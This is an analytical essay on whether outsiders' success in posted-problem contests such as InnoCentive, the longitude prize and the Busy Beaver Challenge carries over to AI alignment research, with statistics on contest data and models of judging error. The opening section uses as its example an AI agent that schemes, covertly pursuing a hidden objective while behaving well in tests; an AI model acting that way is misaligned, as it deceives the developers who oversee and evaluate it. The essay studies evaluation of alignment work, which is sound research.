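# Does outsiders' success on checkable posted problems carry over to AI alignment?

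## The question and the terms it needs

In broadcast search, an organisation publishes a research problem it has not been able to solve and lets anyone submit a solution, usually in the hope of a prize. Companies have done this with problems that had defeated their own laboratories, and people from distant fields have often won. One company observed a pathology (an abnormal change in tissue) while working on a new drug. Leading toxicologists inside and outside the firm could not explain its toxicological significance. The company posted the problem on InnoCentive, a website that runs such contests, and within weeks a scientist with a doctorate in protein crystallography (the study of protein structure using crystals) had solved it with methods common in her own field. Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues (2007), in *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving*, note that she would not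 normally have come across toxicology problems.

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. One question in alignment is whether a newly trained AI agent is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the crystallographer sent in an argument that the agent is not scheming, nobody could mark it right or wrong. A competent schemer would behave well in tests, and the developer cannot safely find out by putting the agent somewhere it could do serious harm.

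Does success like hers carry over to alignment as a whole, or only to the parts that somebody can check? The same question arises for AI risk judgments, which are estimates or arguments about how likely or severe harm from advanced AI is. People from many fields make these judgments too.

### Posting a problem

Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, describe how a contest on InnoCentive works. The seeker is the organisation that posts the problem and judges the submissions, and a solver is a person who submits a solution. The seeker's scientists work with the website's staff to write a two- or three-page statement of the problem, the prize, the deadline and the criteria for success. The website does not screen solvers, who choose which problems to attempt. The seeker evaluates the submissions without knowing who sent them, and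 awards one prize, several, or none.

An outsider is a solver whose expertise is in a field distant from the problem's. Outsiders need not be amateurs; the crystallographer, for example, has a doctorate.

The arrangement depends on the solution criterion, a test stated in advance by which the seeker can tell whether a submission succeeds. Slides from the National Academies reproduce one from June 2001. A seeker offered $25,000 for a way to make a particular organic acid in two steps or fewer, with an overall yield above 80%, a purity above 95%, and a cost below $100 per kilogram. Solvers had to send in two grams of the acid as a white or off-white solid. Ten people from seven countries did so, and a retired scientist with a laboratory in his backyard won. The company's chemists could judge his sample without having to assess him or his laboratory.

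With a criterion of this sort, a solution can also succeed when the judges expected its approach to fail. When the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 in 1714 for a reliable way to find longitude at sea, it specified the required accuracy in fractions of a degree. Isaac Newton, the chief scientific adviser to the board that judged the proposals, had asserted that only an astronomical method could work. The practical solution was a clock built by John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker.

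Jeppesen and Lakhani say that using a market to solve a problem requires a clear statement of the problem and a solution criterion. Practitioners seem to agree. According to the New York Academy of Sciences' *How an Innovation Challenge Advances Scientific Research*, not every scientific puzzle suits a contest, because contests need well-defined problems and very clear criteria for winning.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

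How much of alignment meets that condition? *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum, an idea it takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Crisp tasks, at one end, have clear evaluation criteria, and experts reliably agree on the correct answers. Fuzzy tasks, at the other end, lack clear evaluation criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them.

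Alignment contains both crisp and fuzzy tasks. Writing the code for an experiment that tests whether a model answers honestly is a crisp task, since the code either runs the intended experiment or does not. Deciding what the result implies about the model's honesty in ordinary use is a fuzzy one. Bowkis and colleagues think that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment than in research that aims to make AI systems more capable. A capabilities researcher can train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. An alignment researcher who wants to know whether a deployed model will take harmful actions that nobody intended has to work with a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the property of interest. An honesty test is a proxy, and so is an experiment on a weaker and safer model, and somebody still has to judge how well the proxy reflects that property.

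Some fuzzy tasks are nonetheless easy to supervise. Few people could define exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but nearly everyone can tell whether a picture has a bus in it. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term hard-to-supervise fuzzy task for a fuzzy task on which human judgment is also systematically flawed. This is a stronger condition than disagreement, and it can hold even when reviewers agree. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. A panel of them would have marked an essay on the aether very consistently but wrongly. So when a task is hard to supervise, agreement among reviewers is weak evidence that they are right.

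Combining evidence is a task of this kind. Suppose ten papers each give some reason to believe that a new AI agent is not scheming. Together they make a strong case if they are independent, but a much weaker one if they all rest on the same assumption about how such agents behave. A reviewer who misses that assumption may find no fault in any single paper.

People can check some alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. People judge some work only by whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data or whether the mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, as in philosophy or futurism, they have no experiments or proofs and must rely on "just thinking about it". Carlsmith counts a good deal of alignment research as normal science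 and so is optimistic about evaluating it, but he is much less optimistic about evaluating the conceptual research. An argument about outsiders and alignment therefore has to specify which kind of work it concerns.

### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

The literature on contests draws on an older distinction, due to Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence as a field. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed six characteristics of a well-structured problem:

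1. There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical process for applying it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state that might come between them.
3. The solver can likewise represent the possible moves from one state to another.
4. The same goes for any knowledge about the problem that the solver could acquire.
5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the representation reflects the relevant laws of nature with complete accuracy.
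6. All this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

An ill-structured problem does not fully meet at least one of the criteria on the list. Simon did not think the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems was sharp. He also thought that problems almost never start out well structured, and that people make them so by preparing them for a solver. Writing a challenge statement for InnoCentive is this kind of preparation.

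Simon's list overlaps with the crisp and fuzzy spectrum at the first item, the test. The other items mostly describe the solver's search, so a problem can be crisp without being well structured. Bowkis and colleagues treat proving a mathematical result as a standard example of a crisp task, but Simon argued that even formal theorem proving, which looks very orderly, is not well structured for every solver. A computer can check each step of a finished proof, but the person looking for one may need an analogy with some other proof, or a way of thinking foreign to the language of the problem, and nobody can list such resources beforehand. Problems with a clear test and an open-ended search presumably suit outsiders best. They match the problems for which Jeppesen and Lakhani recommend contests, those with clear solution criteria and great uncertainty about the approach.

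A question can be stated precisely and still have no usable test. The best move in a chess position has an exact meaning in principle, but Simon pointed out that in practice a program has to maximise an approximate score, and the highest-scoring move can be far from the one that wins. Chess is therefore ill structured by his sixth condition. Similarly, the question about the scheming agent has fairly definite terms and a yes-or-no answer, but no one has a test that would settle it.

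A loosely stated problem can also turn out to be easy to recognise as solved, as with the picture of the bus. The company with the puzzling pathology was arguably in a similar position, because its scientists had not anticipated an answer from crystallography but accepted one when it came. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a 2026 series of posts on measuring what AI systems can do, separates fuzziness that comes from an unclear goal from fuzziness that comes from difficulty in checking whether anyone has met a clear one. The difference matters a great deal for contests, because a seeker can often fix an unclear goal by writing a better problem statement, but better wording doesn't help when no one can check whether the goal has been met.

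Instead, a seeker can sometimes cut out a checkable subproblem, a part of the larger problem with its own solution criterion. Simon described an architect doing this. Designing a house is ill structured as a whole because it has no definite test, but the architect soon arrives at smaller, well-structured tasks that do have one, such as designing a heating system that keeps the rooms at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is 5 below zero outside.

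He also saw the danger that people who solve the pieces tend to neglect how the pieces affect one another. He quoted an account of how the British Admiralty designed battleships. Each department had a fairly definite job, and the departments generally discovered that their requirements conflicted only once the drawings were nearly complete. When an outsider solves a checkable subproblem of alignment, someone must still judge whether the solution helps with the whole problem, and that judgment is often fuzzy.

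### The inference from contests to alignment

The case for expecting outsiders to help with alignment usually goes roughly as follows.

1. When organisations post hard problems openly, outsiders often win.
2. Outsiders win because they bring methods that people in the problem's own field do not use.
3. Progress on alignment requires methods that people now working on alignment do not use.
4. So we should expect outsiders to contribute to alignment.

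Contest records are direct evidence on whether outsiders win. Jeppesen and Lakhani found that InnoCentive's solvers were more likely to succeed the further they judged a problem to be from their own expertise. The explanation that outsiders win because they use different methods is a theory. It holds that a solver brings a way of representing the problem and a set of rules for searching for a solution, and that changing either can make a hard problem easy. For example, a circle is awkward to describe with horizontal and vertical coordinates but simple to describe with a distance and an angle. A different method must also be relevant to the problem, and any one outsider is unlikely to have one that is.

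The claim that alignment requires new methods is a judgment about the state of the field, and no contest record can establish it. Bowkis and colleagues lend it some support when they write that considerable effort has brought minimal progress on training AI agents to do hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks well. Even if the claim is true, the missing method may not already exist in another discipline.

The list also leaves out the premise that someone can recognise a good contribution when it arrives. This can go unstated in a posted contest because the solution criterion covers it, and "winning" already means that the seeker has examined the submission and accepted it. But broadcast search depends on the premise. Each solver has a small chance of success, and the chance that somebody succeeds grows with every new solver who brings different tools. This helps the seeker only if they can pick out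 the good submission, since otherwise more solvers just means more submissions to search through.

One reply is that science has often managed without an immediate test. Physicists eventually gave up the aether after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905, and perhaps alignment researchers will sort good ideas from bad in the same slow way. Bowkis and colleagues doubt it because the decisive experiment may be to deploy a dangerous system, a reason Charlie Griffin (2026) also gives in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*.

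### A hearing and belief

If the inference holds for at least part of alignment, it could justify giving an outsider's work a hearing, or the stronger step of believing an outsider's claim before anyone has checked it. Giving work a hearing means reading it carefully and testing it where possible, without marking it down because of its author's field.

Giving outsiders a hearing requires less support than believing them before checking. They deserve a hearing if they are sometimes right and what they might find is worth much more than the time it takes to read them. Believing them before checking requires that claims of that kind, from people of that kind, usually turn out true. In the retired scientist's contest, ten people sent in samples, and the company had good reason to analyse all ten but no reason to believe any of them beforehand. The crystallographer's case is similar, since the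 company could not see her employers or degrees while it judged her submission.

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the title phrase to describe experts passing judgment in fields where they lack competence. He allows that investigating a question in such a field can be proper even when holding a confident opinion on it would not be.

When a problem has a solution criterion, readers who give an outsider a hearing can quickly and reliably decide whether to accept the answer. Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks have no such criterion, so a reader persuaded by an outsider's argument has only its persuasiveness to go on, which is a poor guide on these tasks. The same is true of an insider's argument, and Bowkis and colleagues expect undetected errors from anyone who works on these tasks. Preferring the insider's word would make sense only if experience in the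 field improves judgment on questions that have no test, which researchers can study by experiment.

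## Records of problems posted to open solvers

Much of the evidence that outsiders win posted contests comes from one website, InnoCentive. It gave Jeppesen and Lakhani its records of 166 problems, which 26 firms in ten countries posted between June 2001 and January 2005. The firms made drugs, chemicals and consumer products, among other things. Most had already tried to solve the problem in their own laboratories, some of them for years. Lakhani analysed the same problems in his doctoral thesis, *The Core and the Periphery in Distributed and Self-Organizing Innovation Systems* (2006), and with colleagues in a 2007 paper. InnoCentive had an interest in the results. Two of the 2007 paper's authors worked for the company, and Lakhani joined its scientific advisory board after finishing the analysis.

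### From posting to prize

Solvers at first saw only an abstract of the problem. To read the full statement, they had to accept terms on confidentiality and the transfer of rights. They worked separately and did not know who else was competing. InnoCentive screened the submissions, and the seeker's scientists saw only those that met the stated requirements.

For 58% of the problems, the firm wanted a working sample or a tested procedure with supporting data, which InnoCentive calls a reduction to practice. One firm, for example, wanted something to stabilise an enzyme at high pH. The other 42% needed only a paper solution, a written proposal explaining why it should work. In one of these, the firm wanted the recipe for a stable injectable placebo. Prizes ranged from $2,000 to $105,000 and averaged just under $30,000.

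Of up to 80,000 registered scientists, 14,659 opened at least one full problem statement, 993 submitted a solution and 59 won. On average, about 241 people read each problem and 10 submitted solutions. The firms declared 49 of the 166 problems (29.5%) solved and paid for 75 submissions, since some problems had more than one winner. Four people won prizes for the same problem, which was to find a food-grade polymer that could carry and release another substance. They were an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agribusiness, a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin and an industrial scientist, and their solutions worked by different mechanisms.

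The 29.5% solution rate is hard to judge because Lakhani could find no published figures on how often company laboratories solve comparable problems. It seems respectable, since the firms' own scientists had already failed to solve many of these problems. But having a solution criterion did not guarantee a solution. Solvers succeeded on five of the seven biology problems and 22 of the 71 in chemical synthesis, but on only one of 16 in analytical chemistry and none of 11 in biochemistry.

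Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that a firm can learn from a failed contest that it has divided the problem badly or conceived it in a way that no one can solve. But a firm that couldn't tell good submissions from bad ones would have learned nothing from the 117 failed contests, and might well have paid some of the entrants.

### How far outside the winners were

To find out who won, Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the 993 people who had submitted solutions. Of these, 320 gave complete answers, including 39 winners. One question asked solvers to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether the problem was inside their field of expertise (1), at its boundary (4) or outside it (7).

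People who choose to enter a contest may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect winning, so the study used a two-stage model. The first stage covered 12,786 people who had opened a problem and estimated how their decision to submit a solution depended on the size of the prize, the need for a working sample, the problem's match with their declared interests, the number of problems they had opened before, and their gender and ethnicity as inferred from their names. The second stage covered the 320 respondents and estimated what made a submission win, correcting for the selection in the first stage.

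In the second stage, the chance of winning rose with the problem's distance from the solver's field. The coefficient was 0.087 (standard error 0.045) in a probit model, which converts a weighted sum of a solver's characteristics into a probability using the bell curve.

The manuscript reports that the "odds" of winning rise by 3.3% for each step on the seven-point scale. This must mean percentage points of probability, because applying the published coefficients to a respondent with average characteristics gives a rise of 3.4 points per step. The same calculation gives women who submitted solutions a 23.6-point advantage over men, close to the 23.4% reported as the study's other main result.

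The baseline for these points is strange, however. The same coefficients give the average respondent about a 58% chance of winning, although only 12% of respondents, and 6% of everyone who submitted, had won. The gap comes from the correction for selection, which makes the 58% an estimate for anyone with those characteristics, whether or not they entered. It can be so high only if people who read a problem and sent nothing would have won far more often than those who entered, which is hard to believe. Lakhani and colleagues also ran a simpler analysis without the correction, which is probably a better guide to the size of the effect. In that analysis, solvers who placed the problem completely outside their field were about ten percentage points more likely to win than those who placed it completely inside, which is less than two points per step.

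The statistical support is also thin. The raw correlation between distance and winning was 0.088, so distance alone accounted for less than 1% of the variation in who won. About a tenth of the respondents had worked in teams, and the survey had no questions about their teammates' expertise. When Jeppesen and Lakhani dropped these 36 people, the coefficient shrank a little and its p-value rose from 0.05 to 0.11, so the result was no longer significant by the usual standard. They attribute this to the smaller sample. Winners were also about twice as likely as other solvers to answer the survey, though a check using solvers' declared interests showed no sign that this had distorted the result.

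Most of the solvers were not outsiders in any strong sense. The average distance was 2.9, well short of the boundary of the solver's field. In the slightly different sample in Lakhani's thesis, winners averaged 3.35 and the others 2.79, so even the average winner was working just inside a familiar field. About 65% of solvers had doctorates. Among winners, 72.5% based their submission at least partly on an existing solution, either their own or someone else's. Winners also reported spending about 112 hours on the problem, compared with 33 for the others. The typical winner seems to have been a highly trained specialist who adapted a method they already knew and worked hard on it.

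Jeppesen and Lakhani warn against concluding that people from the most distant fields make the best solvers. Solvers had judged their own knowledge relevant before entering, and people who thought themselves very far from the problem may never have taken part. So the benefit of distance might well reverse for people further from the problem than those who entered.

The problems were also selected, because the firms posted ones that their own specialists had mostly failed to solve. The home field's methods had therefore often been properly tried already. Lakhani reasons that an outside expert of the same type would then be less likely to succeed than one from another field. If he is right, coming from another field is an advantage on problems that insiders have already worked on, and the contest data provide little evidence about problems that are new to everybody.

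The analysis by problem found a stronger pattern than the analysis by solver. A problem was much more likely to be solved if the people who submitted solutions had a wide range of scientific interests between them, although the winners tended to be specialists who each listed few interests. Lakhani notes that the problems which attract varied specialists may be easier, or open to more kinds of solution. The finding therefore does not establish that recruiting a more varied pool would have led to solutions for the problems that went unsolved.

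### Later studies of distance

In *Knowledge Distance, Cognitive Search, and Creativity*, Acar and van den Ende (2016) studied the same question about distance in a later set of InnoCentive contests. They wrote to 3,005 people who had submitted solutions between December 2009 and May 2012, and analysed 230 who had entered contests with a declared winner. Distance alone had no detectable effect on the chance of winning. The odds ratio was 0.99, where 1 means no effect, and the confidence interval ran from 0.76 to 1.29, which leaves room for a modest benefit or harm.

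Acar and van den Ende did find that the effect of distance depended on how many hours solvers reported working and how wide a variety of fields they reported drawing on. Among those who worked long hours and drew on a narrow range of knowledge, solvers further from the problem's field were more likely to win. The reverse was true among those who worked long hours and drew on many fields. Distance hardly mattered for people who put in little time. They explain this by saying that an outsider already has an unusual point of view and needs to learn one unfamiliar field well enough to apply it, while an insider knows the field and needs material from elsewhere to escape its habits.

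This account is plausible, and it fits the crystallographer who solved a toxicology problem with her own field's standard methods. But it rests on an interaction between three variables in a sample of about 220 people. Acar and van den Ende say their data are correlational, and they call for experiments. A second sample from the same website, with the same question, did not reproduce the average advantage of distance.

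Pollok, Lüttgens and Piller (2019), in *Attracting solutions in crowdsourcing contests*, measured how much attention a problem received from solvers, not who won. They argue that a well-articulated problem statement reduces uncertainty for potential solvers. According to *Distance Dilemma in Innovation Crowdsourcing*, a conference paper, distance from the field may also put people off entering, which would limit whatever advantage distant solvers have once they do. Pescher, Hutter and colleagues (2016), in *Whose and which problems get solved?*, examined 1,039 urgent requests for help that employees of a multinational company had sent to one another. Requests in simple language for a broad audience were more likely to get a solution, and so, to the researchers' surprise, were more complex problems. They take the result on simple wording as a sign that solutions may come from people the request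 was not aimed at, though these were all colleagues in one firm.

Two theses used expert panels to rate ideas. In a master's thesis, Sluijter reports that the relationship among a solver's distance, how radical the proposal was and how good it was depended on the solver's education, but could not confirm the results in two of the challenges. Chan (2014), in *The Impact of Sources of Inspiration on the Genesis of Innovative Ideas*, traced the sources of people's ideas and disputes the common belief that distant sources give the best ones.

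The record supports the claim that outsiders sometimes solve problems that specialists had failed to solve. It gives much weaker support to the claim that outsiders win more often than people closer to the field. The first claim is enough to justify opening a contest to everyone, because the seeker pays only for success.

### Working samples and paper solutions

Some problems are unsuitable for posting because they lack a solution criterion, which Jeppesen and Lakhani call the *sine qua non* of using a market for problems. Lakhani thinks a cure for cancer would not be a suitable problem to broadcast, but a method for isolating a specific gene might be. InnoCentive's records contain no problems without a criterion, so nobody can use them to estimate how well outsiders do on such problems.

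Comparing problems that required a working sample with those that required only a paper solution comes closest to testing whether outsiders' success carries over to alignment. A firm can test a sample on its own instruments, but its scientists have to judge a paper solution by reading it, as reviewers of an AI safety proposal would have to. If outsiders succeed only where a firm can measure the result, firms should have accepted fewer solutions to paper problems than to problems that required a sample.

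There is no clear evidence that problems requiring a working sample were solved more or less often than paper problems. Lakhani and colleagues compared the two kinds across 132 problems, allowing for the prize, the field and other differences. Firms were somewhat more likely to declare a working-sample problem solved, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.171). The kind of problem also made no detectable difference to an individual solver's chance of winning (p = 0.460). In his thesis, Lakhani at first found that paper problems were solved more often, but the gap disappeared once he took the size of the prize into account. Firms offered much larger prizes for working samples, so the effects of the prize and the kind of problem are difficult to separate.

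The paper problems are also worth taking seriously because only 30% of the survey's respondents had answered a problem that required a working sample. The distance effect, limited as it is, therefore comes mostly from people who sent in written solutions, which company scientists were willing to accept from people outside their field.

Even so, this is weak evidence about alignment, partly because the paper problems also had solution criteria. For some, solvers had to propose a route to a particular molecule, working backwards from the target and citing published precedents for the reactions. A chemist can look up each reaction to see whether it has worked on similar compounds, then run the whole route in the laboratory at no great risk. Someone reading an argument that a new AI system has no hidden objective has no such precedents to look up and perhaps no safe experiment to run.

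The other reason is that "solved" in the data means only that the firm paid. Payment is good evidence that a working sample met the criterion, but for a paper solution it shows only that the firm's scientists found the proposal convincing. If they accepted solutions to a third of the paper problems and half of those solutions were wrong, the records would look the same as if all of them had been right. To detect the errors, someone would have to check whether the paper solutions worked in use. The only follow-up that Lakhani reports covers 12 solved problems at one anonymous firm, and most of those problems required working samples. Consultants valued the 12 solutions at $10.3 million, against about $400,000 in prizes and administrative costs.

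Judges might wrongly favour outsiders because their solutions seem novel. Jeppesen and Lakhani point out that a firm which has already failed with the usual methods may be biased towards solutions that look different. One of the InnoCentive staff who dealt with the firms told Acar and van den Ende in an interview that winning takes not just a solution but "the most novel solution". This preference does no harm when a submission must also pass a measurement, but when judges have only a written argument to assess, it can help a proposal that is original and wrong.

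The bias can also run the other way, towards familiar ideas. Acar's *Motivations and Solution Appropriateness in Crowdsourcing Challenges for Innovation* describes a 2014 study by Piezunka and Dahlander, who found that organisations that receive a great many suggestions tend to concentrate on familiar ones. This would screen out the unfamiliar solutions an organisation hopes to get by opening a problem to outsiders. A reliable test that takes few resources to run protects against both biases, because the organisation can apply it to every submission without first deciding which look promising.

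### The longitude prize

The longitude prize shows that a seeker can state a criterion in numbers and still end up in a dispute over it. A ship's longitude follows from the difference between local time, which a sailor can read from the sun, and the time at a reference point such as the home port. The Earth turns one degree every four minutes, so a clock that keeps home time to within two minutes over a long voyage gives the longitude to within half a degree, the accuracy Parliament required for the full £20,000.

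On a voyage to Barbados in 1764, John Harrison's fourth timekeeper, a large watch, was wrong by about 39 seconds after nearly seven weeks at sea, about three times better than the full prize required. But the 1714 Act also required the method to prove "practicable and useful at sea", and the Board of Longitude, which judged the proposals, doubted that a single watch could show this. The watch might have been accurate by luck. Nobody but Harrison knew how to make one, and a navy needed hundreds. In 1765 Parliament passed a new act under which Harrison would receive half the money for explaining how the watch worked, and the rest only once copies had proved accurate too.

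Harrison believed that he had met the test and that the judges had changed it. He also had grounds to distrust them, because the Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, sat on the Board and favoured a rival method based on the moon's position. Parliament finally paid Harrison a further £8,750 in 1773, when he was 80. Lakhani writes that Harrison needed 40 years of effort and a special favour from King George III to gain recognition, and blames the delay on how attached the Board and the scientific community were to astronomy.

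The Board may well have behaved unfairly, but its question was reasonable. Parliament wanted a way for ordinary ships to find their position, and the accuracy of one watch on one voyage was a proxy for that. A prize for an AI system that scored above some threshold on a test of honesty would likewise reward a proxy for honesty.

Still, the numerical part of the criterion helped Harrison greatly. Newton had publicly dismissed clocks as a solution, and a board that judged only by argument would probably have agreed with him. The Board had to accept that the watch had kept time on the Barbados trial, though it could still dispute what that result meant.

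### The fifth Busy Beaver number

No such dispute arose over the mathematical problem of finding the fifth Busy Beaver number, which an online group settled in 2024. The problem concerns Turing machines, simple imaginary computers that move along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed table of rules. When machines with five internal states and only the symbols 0 and 1 start on a tape full of zeros, some eventually stop and others run for ever. The fifth Busy Beaver number is the largest number of steps that any of these machines takes before stopping.

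In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state Turing machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. To prove that this was the record, someone had to show that every other five-state machine either stops sooner or never stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether any given Turing machine stops, and every standard technique failed on a handful of the five-state machines.

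Tristan Stérin, then a graduate student, started the Busy Beaver Challenge in 2022 to settle the machines that were still undecided. The group put them online, and anyone could pick some and try to prove that they never stop. Many contributors had no academic credentials in the field. They shared their methods as they went, unlike InnoCentive's solvers, and there was no prize. In 2024 a contributor known only by the pseudonym mxdys completed a proof covering all the machines, about 181 million after the group removed duplicates. The contributor wrote it in Coq, a program that checks each logical step of a proof. Coq accepted the proof, which shows that the answer is 47,176,870.

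A mathematician might reasonably have declined to read a proof of that length on paper from a stranger. Because Coq had checked the proof, nobody had to decide whether mxdys was competent or find out who mxdys was. Readers still had to confirm that the statement Coq had checked was the one mathematicians cared about, but it is short, and specialists can compare it with the textbook definition.

The group also had an advantage over the Board of Longitude, because the number was itself what they wanted to know. A proof settled the question, whereas the Board had to judge whether a method that worked on one voyage would work on another. Parts of alignment that can be stated as theorems could in principle give an unknown contributor the same advantage, but someone would still have to judge whether a theorem about a mathematical model of an AI system also applies to the system itself.

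## Models of when a large and varied pool helps

Problems on InnoCentive were more likely to be solved when the people attempting them had varied interests. Part of the reason may be statistical. Whoever posts a problem uses the best submission and can discard the rest, so they gain from a few excellent submissions even if most are poor. *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) contrasts this with a contest among a company's salespeople. A research department would rather have one outstanding idea and 100 bad ones than 101 good ones, but a marketing department adds up everybody's sales, so it wants all its salespeople to do well.

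If the quality of submissions follows a bell curve, the best of ten submissions lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a hundred 2.51, and the best of a thousand 3.24. For pools of ten or more, multiplying the number of submissions by ten therefore raises the expected best by less than one standard deviation, while doubling the standard deviation doubles the expected distance between the mean and the best submission.

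Suppose the value of submissions has mean 0 and spread 1 for ten insiders, and mean −2 and spread 2 for a hundred outsiders. The typical outsider does much worse than the typical insider, but the best outsider's submission is worth 3.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for the best insider's. The outsiders need both their numbers and their variety to beat the insiders. The best of ten such outsiders would be worth 1.1 on average, and the best of a hundred outsiders with a spread of 1 would be worth 0.5.

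### Types of problem and the number of solvers

More solvers also have a cost. As each one's chance of winning falls, so does the reason to work hard, and some economists had recommended limiting research contests to two entrants. Terwiesch and Xu weigh this loss of effort against the gain from variety for three types of project:

- Expertise-based projects involve little novelty, such as adapting an existing process to a new factory. The result depends on what solvers already know and how hard they work.
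- Ideation projects have no clear specification, such as designing the next generation of ring binder. Solvers cannot predict what the seeker will like.
- Trial-and-error projects have a clear goal but no way to predict what will reach it, such as finding a pill that reduces grey hair. Solvers have to run experiments.

If the seeker cares only about the best submission, Terwiesch and Xu find that opening the contest to everyone is always best for ideation and trial-and-error projects. For expertise-based projects, it depends on whether solvers' expertise varies enough to make up for the effort lost when more people compete. Even when an open contest is the best kind of contest, doing the work in-house can be better. On trial-and-error projects, the solvers' experiments add up, so a firm could run them all itself and gains from a contest only if outsiders can experiment more cheaply.

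Fuzzy alignment tasks look most like ideation projects, because both lack a clear specification. But the model's result for ideation projects does not carry over to them, because it assumes the uncertainty is about the seeker's taste. A firm can hardly be wrong about which binder it prefers, whereas a developer can easily be persuaded by a faulty argument that its new AI agent is not scheming.

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, tested the trade-off between effort and variety on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to write algorithms. The site split each event's entrants into groups of at most 20 and gave every group the same three problems and 75 minutes to solve them. Some people registered but didn't turn up, so group sizes varied more or less by chance. This let Boudreau and colleagues compare groups of different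 sizes working on the same problem, across 9,661 contests.

Each additional competitor lowered a group's average score by about 4.6 points, against a typical average of 283, but hardly changed the top score overall. The effect on the top score depended on the type of problem. Each additional competitor lowered it by about 5.5 points on problems that drew on one area of knowledge, such as sorting or geometry, and raised it by about 2.2 points on problems that combined several. Single-area problems tend to have a standard approach, while it is less clear what to try on combined ones.

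This supports the idea that adding competitors helps most when nobody knows the right approach, although the gain was small. Nearly all the groups had between 15 and 20 members, so the study cannot show what happens when a pool grows from ten to a hundred. The competitors were all skilled programmers, so the result is evidence about pool size, not about outsiders. Software scored every program against hundreds of test cases, so there was very little judging error.

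### When the judge makes mistakes

*Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) lists four things that determine how good a group's chosen idea will be: the number of ideas, their average quality, their spread, and the group's ability to tell good ideas from bad. The calculation so far covers only the first three.

To account for errors in judging, suppose each submission's score is its true quality plus an error that is unrelated to quality and follows a bell curve with mean 0 and spread t. The seeker picks the submission with the highest score. When two unrelated quantities are added, the squares of their spreads add, so the scores have a spread of √(s² + t²). The top score is, on average, e(n) × √(s² + t²) above the mean.

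Only part of that lead is real, because a submission can score highly by being good or by being lucky. On average, the part that reflects quality is quality's share of the variance in the scores, s²/(s² + t²). Multiplying the lead by this share and adding the mean gives the expected true quality of the seeker's pick:

m + e(n) × s²/√(s² + t²)

For the ten insiders and hundred outsiders, the formula gives these values:

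| Spread of the judge's error (t) | Outsiders' pick | Insiders' pick |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

As the judging error grows, the score becomes a weaker guide to quality, and the expected quality of the pick falls towards its group's average, which is lower for the outsiders. Judging errors can therefore reverse the outsiders' advantage, but only if they are very large. In this example, the two groups' picks are equally good on average when the error has a spread of about 3.7, nearly twice the spread of the outsiders' true quality. The correlation between score and quality is then about 0.48 among the outsiders and 0.26 among the insiders.

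The formula can also be used to decide whether to trust an insider's work or an outsider's when both look equally good. Suppose each group has a submission that scores 3. If the scoring error has a spread of 1, the outsider's submission has an expected quality of 2.0 and the insider's 1.5, because very good work is more common among the outsiders. If the spread is 4, the outsider's expected quality is −1.0 and the insider's 0.2. A seeker should therefore prefer the outsider's submission if the judge is reliable and the insider's if not.

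### Errors that judges share

A seeker can reduce random error by using more judges. If 16 judges each have an error spread of 4 and their errors are independent, their average error has a spread of 4/√16, or 1. The example then moves from the bottom row of the table to the middle one, where the outsiders' pick is worth 2.5 and the insiders' 1.1.

Averaging does not reduce an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates the same fluent but mistaken submission, the average score is as wrong as each judge's. A shared error matters here only if it differs between submissions, because adding two points to every submission's score leaves the ranking unchanged.

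On real panels, judges' errors are presumably partly shared and partly private. If half the variance of each judge's error is shared and half is private, 16 judges reduce the error spread from 4 to about 2.9, and no number of judges can bring it below 2.8. With 16 judges, the outsiders' pick is worth 0.84 and the insiders' 0.50, so the outsiders are ahead again, but by much less than with independent judges. If the judges share all of their error, the insiders stay ahead however many judges there are.

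### Rare but very large errors

Bell-curve errors are fairly harmless because enormous ones almost never occur. When enormous errors are more common, the highest score can be worthless as a guide. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is mainly about AI systems trained to maximise a learned score, but two of its theorems also apply to simply selecting submissions by score. Both assume that the error in the score is independent of true quality. The first covers heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are rare but not very rare. If the errors have a heavy enough tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, then as the seeker raises the threshold, the expected quality of the submissions that pass falls back to the average of all submissions. This happens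 because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error, which is unrelated to quality. The second covers errors with very light tails, including bell-curve errors. With these, raising the threshold keeps increasing the expected quality without limit, as long as quality itself has no upper bound.

A cruder example shows why this is worse for a large pool. Suppose the judge is normally perfect but wildly overrates one submission in 20, regardless of its quality, and the most overrated one always wins. With ten insiders, the chance of at least one such error is 40%, and the winning submission is worth 0.9 on average. With a hundred outsiders, the chance is 99%, and the winner is worth −2.0 on average, the same as an outsider's submission chosen at random. Here a hundred outsiders are worse than ten because each extra submission is another one the judge might overrate.

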